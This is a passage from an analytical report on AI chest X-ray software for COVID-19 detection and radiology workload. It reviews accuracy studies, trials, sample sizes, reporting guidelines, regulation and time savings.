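| Public collections | Not given | Above 0.95 |
| Minnesota, July 2020 | 7,005 (25%) | 0.80 |
| Indiana University hospitals | 10,002 (30%) | 0.76 |
| Emory University hospitals | 2,002 (50%) | 0.72 |
| Minnesota, live, 11–16 November 2020 | 683 (20%) | 0.70 |
| Minnesota, live, 1 January–18 March 2021 | 5,335 (4.8%) | 0.70 |

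These figures come from the preprint. According to Morton (2022), in *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial*, the journal version of June 2022 gives lower figures for the two outside systems, 0.72 for Indiana and 0.66 for Emory. With the journal's figures, external validation predicted the live result quite well, and only the tests on public data and on local data from July overestimated it. Indiana's higher score may be partly due to how its patients were chosen. Its X-rays of uninfected patients were all from 2019 and those of infected patients all from 2020, while Emory's X-rays of both groups were from the same months of 2020.

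Part of the fall from 0.80 to 0.70 probably occurred because the live software had a harder task. It ran only on adults in the emergency department or on the wards whose COVID-19 status was unknown or negative, whereas the July test covered all adult X-rays. Excluding patients with a positive PCR would have removed some of the clearest cases, but a hospital doesn't need software to identify those patients. The researchers also counted a patient as infected if a PCR within four weeks of the X-ray was positive, so anyone who caught the virus after the X-ray would count as a missed infection.

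The software wrote its score into the patient's electronic record, so it did not run entirely silently. The hospitals also spent eight weeks teaching staff about the tool and its experimental status. But the researchers only compared the scores with PCR results. They did not measure whether the scores changed any doctor's decisions or benefited any patient.

The network did better in severe disease, but its scores there were still low. In live use, the median score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.2 for infected patients who later needed intensive care, 0.1 for other infected patients and 0.0 for uninfected ones.

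Sun and colleagues also write that a high score is typically correct. For the longer live period, they report a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.97 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.45. These figures would mean that the software found 116 of the 258 infected patients and raised about four false alarms among 5,077 uninfected ones, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.70. The reported precision also rose as infection became rarer, from 0.95 at a prevalence of 7.1% to 0.98 at 3.5%, although positive predictive value would normally fall.

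The numbers make more sense if they describe the software's negative results. In that case, 97% of negative results were correct and specificity was 45%. Sensitivity then works out to roughly 73%, and only about 6% of positive results were correct. Labeling all 5,335 patients uninfected would have been correct 95% of the time.

Accuracy also differed between groups of patients in the longer live period:

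| Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.72 (0.67–0.77) |
| Women | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) |
| White | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
| Black | 0.72 (0.62–0.81) |
| Asian | 0.94 (0.86–1.0) |
| Other | 0.82 (0.71–0.93) |

Only about 19 of the infected patients were Asian, so the 0.94 is less certain than its interval suggests. The researchers think the tool performed better for men and minority patients because they tended to be more severely ill, and conclude that it performs equitably. That conclusion is generous, because the tool worked worst for the largest group of patients, but it seems unlikely to worsen the disadvantage that minority patients already faced.

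A test with an AUROC of 0.70 may be worth using. Sun and colleagues point out that white blood cell count has an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 for appendicitis, and doctors find it useful alongside the patient's symptoms. An X-ray score could also help if it gave doctors information they did not already have. The study did not compare the score with a doctor's estimate from fever, oxygen level and recent contacts, so it does not show whether the score adds information.

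The tool's published description, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)*, recommends a separate operating threshold for each institution. The researchers chose the thresholds that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or *s* − *F* in the notation used earlier. That choice contains a hidden judgement about harm. Net benefit is *ps* − *w*(1 − *p*)*F*, and it is proportional to *s* − *F* only when

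*w* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

Maximising the index gives one missed infection the same weight as 20 needless isolations at the 4.8% prevalence of early 2021, but only three at July's 25%. The harm of a needless isolation had not changed between those months, so a hospital should choose *w*, the relative weight of the two errors, before working out the threshold.

### The Glasgow study

Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues (2021), in *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model for patients*, report a better AUROC, 0.86, for a network called CovIx. They trained it on 8,239 X-rays taken between March and May 2020 at 14 hospital sites in and around Glasgow, and tested it on 3,289 taken between June and September in the same health board's emergency departments. All the test patients had symptoms of COVID-19, and 249 of these X-rays (7.6%) came from infected patients. The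 lead developers worked for the company that built the software.

CovIx had an overall sensitivity of 55%, and 40% of its positive results were correct. The sensitivity of "up to 0.83" in the paper's summary is for patients aged about 49 to 60. The researchers counted 226 false positives, which implies a specificity of about 93%. In a hospital waiting for PCR results, a flag from CovIx would have been a useful warning, raising the chance of infection from 8% to 40%, but an X-ray without a flag would have lowered it only to about 4%.

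The word "prospective" in the title means that the test patients came after the training patients. The researchers worked on de-identified images in a secure research environment and describe no live use in the emergency departments, so the study belongs to the earliest stage in the table above. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test CovIx at an independent institution.

They did, however, externally validate two other networks. On the Glasgow images, COVID-Net had an AUROC of 0.54 and flagged 98% of X-rays as COVID-19. DeepCOVID-XR, the Northwestern software, had matched five radiologists in its own region with an AUROC of 0.88. In Glasgow, its AUROC was 0.65 and it found 7% of the infections. As a rival team, they may not have run these networks as the developers intended. The patients also differed. Nearly all of DeepCOVID-XR's original test images were front-to-back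 views, which are common in patients too ill to stand, compared with 28% of the Glasgow images. Even so, a Glasgow hospital that had installed DeepCOVID-XR because of its published results would have missed nearly every infected patient at the threshold used.

To check for false alarms, the researchers also ran CovIx on 5,000 emergency X-rays taken before the pandemic. It flagged 156 of them, or 3%, giving a specificity of 97%, which equals WHO's minimum for a COVID-19 test. However, these X-rays came from a general mix of emergency patients, and specificity fell to about 93% among patients whom doctors suspected of having the disease.

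Four radiologists read the first 100 test X-rays, of which 17 came from infected patients. CovIx detected 14 of the 17, while the radiologists' joint verdict was correct for seven. With so few cases, the exact 95% interval for the software's sensitivity is 57% to 96%. Since CovIx detected only 55% of infections in the full test set, these 17 were probably easier for it than the rest.

### What randomised trials have found

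No published randomised trial appears to have tested X-ray software for detecting COVID-19. *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* (Bercean, Birhala and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial, but of AI that measures the disease on CT scans. A company registered an observational study of COVID-19 X-ray software, *Evaluation of a COVID-19 Pneumonia CXR AI Detection Algorithm* (2020), with a target of 4,000 people. A copy of the registry entry lists the study's status as unknown.

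The closest trial took place in a Seoul emergency department (Hwang, Goo and colleagues, 2023, *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Patients With Acute*). The researchers randomly assigned 3,576 patients with acute respiratory symptoms to have their X-rays read by on-duty trainee radiologists with or without commercial AI software. They reviewed each patient's medical record at least 30 days later to establish who had an acute chest disease. With the software, the trainees found 67.2% of the cases and had a false-positive rate of 19.3%, compared with 66.0% and 18.5% without it.

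The trial does not exclude a modest effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the odds ratio on sensitivity runs from 0.70 to 1.49, so from a baseline of 66%, sensitivity with the software could be anywhere from about 58% to 74%. Still, trainees in this emergency department gained almost nothing from the software, although reader studies had suggested that less experienced doctors gain the most.

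*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that measured what happened to patients after the reading, using 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and taken at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software moved X-rays it flagged as abnormal to the front of the reporting queue. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

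Readers could see the software's marks on the images in both groups, so the trial tested only the reordering of the queue. The researchers suggest that reports came too late to affect the next steps in care because the hospitals had little spare capacity for immediate reporting and further tests. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for CT the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. A hospital with no free isolation bed would have similar difficulty acting on a fast COVID-19 result.

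Most published trials of medical AI are more encouraging. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported a positive result on their main measure. That share may be inflated because some disappointing trials are never published, and many of the 86 were in gastroenterology. The Seoul and English trials are better guides to what a hospital should expect of chest X-ray software.

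Trials are also starting in places with few radiologists. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* sets out the protocol for LuAna, a trial of software that helps general practitioners read X-rays of adults with respiratory complaints. The trial has a stepped-wedge design, in which every site begins without the software and the sites then switch to it at different times. Its main outcome is the doctors' accuracy measured against expert radiologists, so the trial will test image reading more directly than patients' health.

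### How many people an accuracy study needs

To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d* on either side, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*d*²

infected people. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or 246. Uninfected people contribute nothing to the estimate, but the researchers cannot know in advance who is infected, so they must recruit *n*/*p* people altogether.

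| Expected sensitivity and margin | Infected people needed | Participants at 2% prevalence | At 20% | At 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, within 10 points | 62 | 3,100 | 310 | 100 |
| 80%, within 5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 1,230 | 397 |
| 50%, within 5 points | 385 | 19,250 | 1,925 | 621 |

The 62% column corresponds to the hospital patients in the Cochrane review. A study of about 400 such patients estimates sensitivity as precisely as a study of 12,300 people who feel well. This largely explains why researchers tested these networks on hospital patients and why so little is known about how they perform on everyone else.

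A study of 12,300 people would also have about an even chance of finding fewer than 246 infections. To have a 90% chance of finding at least 246, it would need around 13,300 people. Separate estimates by age, sex or ethnic group would require many more. The Minnesota researchers planned for at least 5,000 scores and obtained 5,335, but had only about 19 infected Asian patients.

Recruiting known patients and healthy controls separately would reduce the numbers needed, but it would bring back the biases that made the early results look so good. Pooling the PCR tests is a better way to save. With eight people per pool at 2% prevalence, 12,300 people would need about 3,400 tests, though pooling loses some sensitivity. Swabbing only people with a positive X-ray would save more tests but, as in Delhi, leave the cases missed by X-ray uncounted.

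Prospective studies can also stop early if the results are bad. After about 2,500 participants, a study at 2% prevalence would have around 50 infected people. If the network had flagged only 10 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 10% to 34%. That would be enough to show that the network was unsuitable for screening, without recruiting the other 10,000 participants.

### A trial of screening people without symptoms

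An accuracy study of this kind should come before any trial of screening. If signs of infection were visible on X-rays as rarely as in Singapore, a network with 90% specificity would detect at most about 12% of infections, too few for a trial to show any effect on the spread of the virus. If instead the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity were above, say, 50%, a trial would be worth its cost.

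That trial would have to randomise whole groups, such as care homes, workers' dormitories or villages, because isolating one infected person protects the others around them. It should take place where the case for X-ray screening is strongest, in areas where swabs take days to reach a laboratory. Some sites would screen everyone by X-ray and the others would use antigen tests. If antigen tests had run out, the comparison sites would quarantine contacts under the usual rules, without testing them.

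Staff at every site would also take a PCR swab from everyone and send it away, and each person would follow the PCR result once it arrived. Both groups would therefore keep access to PCR, and the trial would measure the effect of the X-ray while people wait for that result. The main outcome should be the share of initially uninfected people who catch the virus over the next four weeks, because screening is meant to prevent infections. The researchers would also need to record hospital admissions, staff hours, days of needless isolation, and the time between each test and the start of isolation.

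Suppose 5% of people at the comparison sites would become infected and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the X-ray sites have 4%. If people were independent, each group would need

7.84 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96]/0.01² ≈ 6,700 people

People at one site tend to be infected together, so each extra person there adds less information. With *m* people per site and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the sample size must rise by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For sites of 100 people and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, and each group needs about 13,400 people at 134 sites. An outbreak could easily produce a higher ρ and require more sites.

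The English lung cancer trial had some useful safeguards. Its software did not change during the study, an independent statistician analysed the results, and notices in each department told patients how to opt out, though only one patient did so. A COVID-19 screening trial should ask each participant for consent rather than just offer a chance to opt out, because participants would receive radiation only for the study, whereas the English patients were having X-rays anyway. The trial should exclude children and pregnant women. Staff would tell everyone with a clear X-ray to keep taking precautions, and a radiologist would promptly read any image that suggested another serious disease. An independent committee should have the power to stop the trial if infections rose at the X-ray sites.

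### Reporting guidelines

Four guidelines list what researchers should include when they write up studies of medical AI. Each covers a different kind of study.

| Guideline | Kind of study | Examples of what authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from and how the researchers divided them, how they tested the software, and whether accuracy differs between groups |
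| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small-scale early use with live patients | How clinicians used the output, safety problems, and changes to the software during the study |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Protocols for randomised trials | The software version, the handling of poor-quality images, and the planned analysis of errors |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of completed randomised trials | The same details as actually carried out, and how the output contributed to decisions |

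Such details matter to a hospital because, if a paper on the Minnesota software had not mentioned the images the software set aside, a buyer would have expected it to handle every image. Had a STARD-AI checklist existed in 2020, it would also have prompted developers to explain how they divided a public collection between training and testing, which many did not report.

The guidelines cover only how studies are reported. Researchers can fully describe a badly designed study, and completing a checklist is not grounds for regulatory approval. A completed form can also be unclear, as in the published description of the Minnesota tool, which lists diagnosis as both an intended use and an excluded one.

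### Permission to sell the software

In the United States, software that analyses medical images to help diagnose disease is a medical device, and its maker needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Most chest X-ray software goes through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers typically submit accuracy results on stored images, sometimes with a reader study, and seldom a randomised trial. A product that claimed to screen healthy people for COVID-19 in place of PCR would probably have no equivalent to cite and therefore need a more demanding review. Makers can also ask the FDA to agree in advance to specified kinds of update, so that they need not apply again each time they retrain a network.

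The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent organisation (a notified body) must assess the software before sale, and the maker must keep collecting evidence afterwards. The EU's AI Act will add further requirements, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act originally set August 2027 as the date these would start to apply to medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

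Permission to sell a product does not establish that patients benefit from it. The software in the English lung cancer trial had a class IIb certificate, and some hospitals already used it routinely. Yet Woznitza and colleagues note that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what to use, had found too little evidence to recommend any such product.

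Regulators relaxed these rules in 2020. The FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation for an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product *may* be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. In April 2020 the agency also said it would not object if manufacturers made certain changes to imaging equipment and image-analysis software without the usual clearance, provided the changes created no undue risk. In Europe, national authorities could allow a device onto their own markets before the normal assessment if public health required it. The EU also postponed its new device regulation by a year, to May 2021.

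### Whether an emergency justifies lower standards

When no other test is available, a hospital that waits a year for a trial spends that year putting infected patients beside uninfected ones, and the wave may have passed by then. Doctors in Milan and Wuhan were already acting on X-rays and CT scans without trials, so the fair comparison for a neural network in March 2020 was a tired trainee reading images at night. Supporters of early use can also argue that uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse the software. If it is as likely to be better than expected as worse, an official could reasonably base the decision on its expected accuracy.

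With these networks, though, the possible harm was much larger than the possible benefit. If one missed infection counts as much as ten needless isolations, a network with the 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity that Zhang and colleagues measured in Wisconsin would have a net benefit of 51 in the town of 10,000 people with 200 infections, where finding one infection counts as 1. A network that performed as COVID-Net did in Glasgow would flag about 9,800 people and have a net benefit of about −760. For the expected net benefit to be positive, the town would have to be 94% sure that it had bought the first kind of network. Published accuracy could not have given it that confidence, because COVID-Net's published figures were higher than those of the Wisconsin network.

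Staff would notice within a day that the software was flagging nearly everybody. Short tests on live patients can also expose less obvious failures. In Minnesota, a six-day test on 683 X-rays gave an AUROC of 0.70 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.75), and the later 11-week study gave the same figure. A hospital in the middle of a wave could therefore have learned in about a week that its network's AUROC was well below the 0.95 seen on public data. Silent running puts no patient at risk and gives results fastest when infections are common, so an emergency is a poor reason to skip it.

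The FDA's experience with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, shows the danger of relying on manufacturers' own checks. In March 2020 the agency let companies sell these tests without first reviewing their data. Many proved inaccurate, and in early May the FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for emergency authorisation.

Randomised trials are also possible in an emergency. The United Kingdom's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and its investigators announced in June that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. X-ray software would suit a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals adopt it in random order, because a health service cannot install it everywhere on the same day. Hospitals still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and none would wait longer than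 installation required.

How far to lower the standard should depend on the consequences of a mistake. In the spring of 2020, a week of silent running followed by supervised use would have been a defensible minimum for an emergency department assigning breathless patients to wards while they waited for PCR results. The hospital could also have used those results to measure how often the network was wrong. A town that isolated healthy people based on an X-ray alone would have had no such check, and a week of silent running on 683 of its residents would have included only about 14 infected people, far too few to show whether the network was useful.

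## Whether radiologists would have less work

A hospital can measure a network's accuracy by running it in the background for a week, but it can't measure how much work the network would save, because radiologists still read every X-ray that week. Conclusion B, that an automated system would reduce radiologists' workload, depends on which tasks the hospital lets them stop doing once the software is in use.

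"Workload" can refer to the number of images a radiologist reads, the minutes each image takes, the time patients wait for a report, or the responsibility for mistakes. The number of images and the minutes per image determine the total reading time:

reading time = *N*(1 − *c*)*t* + *e*

Here *N* is the number of X-rays taken, *c* the share that the software reports without a radiologist, *t* the minutes a radiologist spends on each of the others, and *e* the extra minutes spent checking the software's output. The formula does not include waiting time, and an image that takes one minute to read may sit in a queue for two days. The value of *c* often depends on who takes responsibility, because a hospital can leave an image unread by a radiologist only if someone is prepared to answer for anything missed.

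Hospitals can use chest X-ray software in four ways.

| Use | What the software does | Effect on total reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the queue | Moves suspicious X-rays to the front | None directly |
| Clearing normal images | Reports an X-ray as normal, with no radiologist involved | Falls, because *c* rises |
| Drafting reports | Writes text for a radiologist to check and sign | Falls if checking and correcting take less time than writing |
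| Second reading | Compares its findings with the finished report and returns disagreements | Rises, because *e* rises |

Screening healthy people by X-ray increases *N*, whichever of these uses the hospital chooses.

### Radiologist shortages in 2020 and now

Premise 3, that radiologists are not always available, was true in 2020 and still is. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2020 workforce census put the UK's shortage of consultant radiologists at 33%. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortfall of 30%, projected to rise to 40% by 2028, and an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. The college's data for 2025 show the shortage getting worse, according to Cambrian News' *Staff shortages causing ‘extremely dangerous’ delays to diagnosis and cancer care* (2026). Some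 of the shortage comes from recruitment freezes in radiology departments, which the college has asked the government to act on (Royal College of Radiologists, *RCR calls for urgent government intervention on recruitment freezes*).

These figures describe a long-standing backlog of routine work, not a delay in COVID-19 testing. In the spring of 2020, many radiologists had fewer images to read than usual because hospitals had postponed routine scans. Naidich and colleagues reported in *Impact of the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Pandemic on Imaging Case Volumes* (2020) that Northwell Health, a large hospital group in New York, performed 28% fewer imaging examinations in weeks 10 to 16 of 2020 than in the same weeks of 2019.

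That count covers every kind of imaging in one American hospital group, and chest imaging elsewhere may have changed differently. Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues (2023), who worked in Moscow, write in *AI-Based CXR First Reading* that the pandemic brought more imaging and a shortage of medical staff, which left less time for each report. They give no counts.

Where radiologists were on hand, reading the X-ray was seldom the slow step. Sim, Ting and colleagues (2022) report in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* that, before Singapore's national screening centre installed any software, the average X-ray there had a finished report nine minutes after staff took it. A PCR result took hours, not counting transport. Rural hospitals like those Biradar and colleagues had in mind lacked radiologists. Software could benefit patients there by giving them a reading they would otherwise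 go without, but it would not reduce any radiologist's workload.

### X-rays that nobody would otherwise have taken

Suppose the town of 10,000 people, 2% of them infected, screens everyone by X-ray. At one minute per image, a radiologist would need about 167 hours, or more than four 40-hour weeks, to read them all. Reading only the roughly 2,763 X-rays that would come out positive at Cochrane's accuracy would take about 46 hours. Screening with swabs instead would leave the radiologist no images to read.

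A more specific network would give radiologists less to read. With the 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity that Zhang and colleagues measured in Wisconsin, it would flag about 590 X-rays, which would take about 10 hours to read. That is tolerable for a town of this size, but it would still add to radiologists' work.

Other staff would have far more work than the radiologist. The table uses round figures for the time per person, and only the number of follow-up scans comes from data.

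| Task | Assumption | Hours for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every X-ray | 1 minute each | 167 |
| Reading only the positives | 1 minute each | 46 |
| Taking the X-rays | 5 minutes each | 833 |
| Cleaning the equipment | 3 minutes each | 500 |
| Reading follow-up CT scans | 130 scans, 10 minutes each | 22 |

Swabbing 10,000 people also takes hundreds of hours, but health workers with brief training can do it, while X-rays require radiographers. The American College of Radiology warned that a room might have to stand empty for an hour after an infected patient. That would be a serious obstacle in screening, since staff would not know who was infected. A portable machine in a tent or a well-ventilated hall would avoid most of the delay.

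The number of follow-up scans comes from the English lung cancer trial of Woznitza and colleagues, in which expert reviewers recommended a CT scan for suspected lung cancer or a lung nodule on 1,231 of 93,326 X-rays, about 130 per 10,000. That count covers only X-rays on which the software and the radiology report disagreed, so it leaves out those on which both found something wrong. The patients had an average age of 59 and a doctor's reason for the X-ray, so a whole town would probably have fewer such findings. Some of these scans would find a treatable cancer. Software also doesn't always lead to more scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026) describes a Spanish hospital whose emergency department made fewer specialist referrals after it installed chest X-ray software, with no rise in CT use. However, that was a before-and-after comparison of patients who were having X-rays anyway.

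Tuberculosis programmes leave out the radiologist. A COVID-19 programme could do the same only if it had PCR to check the positives, but it could then use PCR on pooled swabs instead of screening with X-rays.

Conclusion B is much better supported when the hospital would take the X-rays anyway, as in Zhao and colleagues' plan, because radiologists would already have to spend 167 hours reading every 10,000 images.

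### Reordering the queue

If 100 X-rays are waiting for one radiologist who spends a minute on each, the average wait for a report is 50.5 minutes. If software moves the 10 most urgent images to the front, their average wait falls to 5.5 minutes, while the average for the other 90 rises to 55.5. The average across all 100 is still 50.5 minutes, and the radiologist still works for 100 minutes. Reordering can therefore help the sickest patients a great deal while slightly delaying everyone else's reports, but it doesn't reduce the radiologist's work.

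When the software at the Singapore centre detected pneumonia, the hospital's system moved that X-ray to the top of the radiologists' list. Radiologists still read every image and made the final diagnosis. Sim and colleagues' data cover 9,431 X-rays: 4,277 for training, 1,440 from a week-long trial run and 3,714 from live use.

In live use the software had an AUROC of 0.95, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 97%. These figures measure how well it matched senior radiologists' judgement of whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, not how well it detected infection. Of the 607 patients with a positive PCR, the software flagged 48 (8%). It flagged 252 X-rays in total. If each came from a different patient and all patients without a positive PCR were uninfected, it also flagged about 7% of the uninfected. As a COVID-19 test, it was therefore little better than choosing people at random. Sim and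 colleagues point out that most people at the centre had mild symptoms or none, so this is one of the few live tests in roughly the population that conclusion A concerns.

The average wait for a report fell from nine minutes to seven, or 22%, between the three weeks before the software went live and the three weeks after. The department's target was one hour. Reordering the images could not have caused the fall by itself, because it leaves the average wait unchanged if radiologists read the same number of images at the same speed. Radiologists may have read faster after seeing the software's result, or there may have been fewer patients. The study had no comparison group that could separate these explanations, and it measured the wait for a report rather than the time a radiologist spent on it. Sim and colleagues say that the centre had too few positive cases to show whether the software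 improved efficiency, and they expect larger gains where queues are long.

Queues are long in England, where doctors order more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, about 2.2 million of them from general practice. In the English trial, faster reports did not bring forward CT scans or cancer diagnoses, and part of the 13-hour difference in the median wait may have come from delays to the comparison group. The trial switched prioritisation on and off by day and waits were around two days, so X-rays from different days would often have been in the same queue. Flagged images from "on" days could then have overtaken images from "off" days.

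Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals not to include queue reordering when they install such software for this purpose. Reordering might help more on a COVID-19 ward with free isolation beds.

### Clearing normal X-rays

Software can reduce the number of X-rays radiologists read only if it reports some of them alone. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of commercial software on consecutive X-rays of 1,529 adults, taken at four hospitals around Copenhagen in January 2020. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The software cleared an X-ray only if it classified it as normal with high confidence.

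The software correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%). That was only 7.8% of all the X-rays, because most of these hospital patients had something abnormal. It also cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, giving it a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' own radiology reports. One of these 10 mistakes was critical. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies it as a subtle pneumonic opacity, which is also how early COVID-19 pneumonia can look.

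At one minute per image, clearing 130 of every 1,529 X-rays would save about 14 of the 167 hours it takes to read 10,000 X-rays. The true saving is probably smaller, because normal images are quicker to read. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists averaged 39 seconds on breast images that software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. If the same ratio held for chest X-rays, the saving would be about 9 hours.

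The same Danish group later looked for a better threshold, using X-rays of 1,961 patients. This time they counted an X-ray as "unremarkable" even if it showed minor findings from a predefined list of harmless ones. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three settings, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Sensitivity for remarkable X-rays | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays correctly cleared | Remarkable X-rays missed, of 1,231 |
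|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 9% | About 1 |
| 99% | 47.1% | 18% | About 12 |
| 98% | 52.7% | 20% | About 25 |

At these settings the software missed fewer critical findings than the hospitals' reports did, but its mistakes were worse on average. When the researchers lowered its sensitivity to match the reports, at 87.2%, it missed critical findings on 2.2% of X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports, according to HCPLive. Louis Plesner suggests in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software does not. He concludes that software reporting without a radiologist must be more sensitive than a radiologist, and that hospitals should test one of these thresholds on live patients before using it widely.

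Outpatients are healthier, so software can clear more of their X-rays. In *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024), software cleared about 20% of X-rays from 14,057 outpatients and missed significant findings in 0.06% of cases, none of them critical. Software saves the most work on X-rays required by law or an employer, where most people are healthy. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that clears X-rays, and the next table uses its counts. The table's Danish row gives the share of all X-rays cleared, while the review gives the share of normal X-rays cleared, which is 28%.

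| Setting | X-rays | Cleared | Abnormal X-rays missed | Abnormal share of those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (4%) | 0.08% |
| Several sites, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 0.10% |
| Preventive examinations, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) | 0.09% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 of 12,711 (2%) | 5.0% |
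| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 (1%) | 7.7% |

In the Emirates, software could have spared radiologists from reading about 936,000 images, or 15,600 hours of work at a minute each. This is the best evidence for conclusion B in the chest X-ray literature, though it does not concern COVID-19. The Indian row shows how such figures can mislead. Only one in a thousand of the cleared X-rays was abnormal, about the same as in the Emirates, yet the software had missed a third of all abnormal X-rays. When nearly everyone is healthy, almost any software will have a low error rate among the images it clears.

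The Moscow results look better than they probably are. The calculation seems to have assumed that all 260,058 X-rays the software flagged were abnormal. That would mean 45% of people having a preventive examination had an abnormal X-ray, but the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. Only the Moscow study and the one in the Singapore hospital were prospective. The reviewers call the software ready for clinical use, but they ran the Moscow study themselves.

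A product can also perform worse in live use than in testing. Part of the same Moscow team ran a commercial product on 4,752 X-rays from the city's hospitals and clinics in November and December 2020. On a curated set of local images, it had an AUROC of 0.94 and a sensitivity of 90%. In live use, these fell to 0.84 and 77%, measured against radiologists' reports. The researchers had to exclude another 621 X-rays, more than a tenth of the total, for faults such as a rotated patient or a side view. Vasilev and colleagues concluded in 2023 that hospitals should use the product only when they are seriously short of staff. Some hospitals were that short of staff in 2020, but a product that misses 23% of abnormal X-rays could not safely have cleared images without a radiologist.

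More recent results vary just as widely. Gobira, Moreira do Amaral and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, tested ChestEye on 1,470 patients at a public hospital in São Paulo, where reports took between two days and a week. ChestEye found nothing wrong on 93 of the 263 X-rays that radiologists had reported as abnormal. A stricter threshold would have reduced that number, and some of the radiologists' reports may have been wrong, since only one person had read each X-ray. Gobira and colleagues conclude that ChestEye should not replace radiologists.

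Of the 558 people with lung cancer in the English trial, 22 had an X-ray that the software called normal and the human reader called abnormal. Another 53 had an X-ray that the software called abnormal and the human reader called normal, and they waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. If a hospital had let this software clear every image it called normal, no human reader would have flagged the X-rays of the 22. The other 53 could have been helped only if someone had acted on the software's flags.

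An X-ray that the AI reads as normal does not rule out COVID-19, since many infected people have normal X-rays. During a COVID-19 wave, a hospital could save the time radiologists spend on these images but would still have to swab the patients.

### Drafting reports

Software that drafts reports is meant to reduce the time a radiologist spends on each image, while leaving the radiologist in charge of every one. Between November 2023 and April 2024, Northwestern Medicine, a group of 11 hospitals in Illinois, used its own system to draft reports on X-rays of all parts of the body. According to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, researchers compared 23,960 examinations reported using the system with examinations of the same types reported without it. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025)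 reported a productivity gain of up to 40%. Physics World reported an average gain in documentation efficiency of 15.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

If total reading time fell by 15.5%, 10,000 X-rays would take 141 hours instead of 167. The 26 hours saved is more than the Danish software would have saved by clearing images in 2023, and radiologists would still read every image. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the radiologists or the patients may explain part of the gain. HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* (2025) reports that a reader study in *Radiology* also found that radiologists read chest X-rays faster with drafts.

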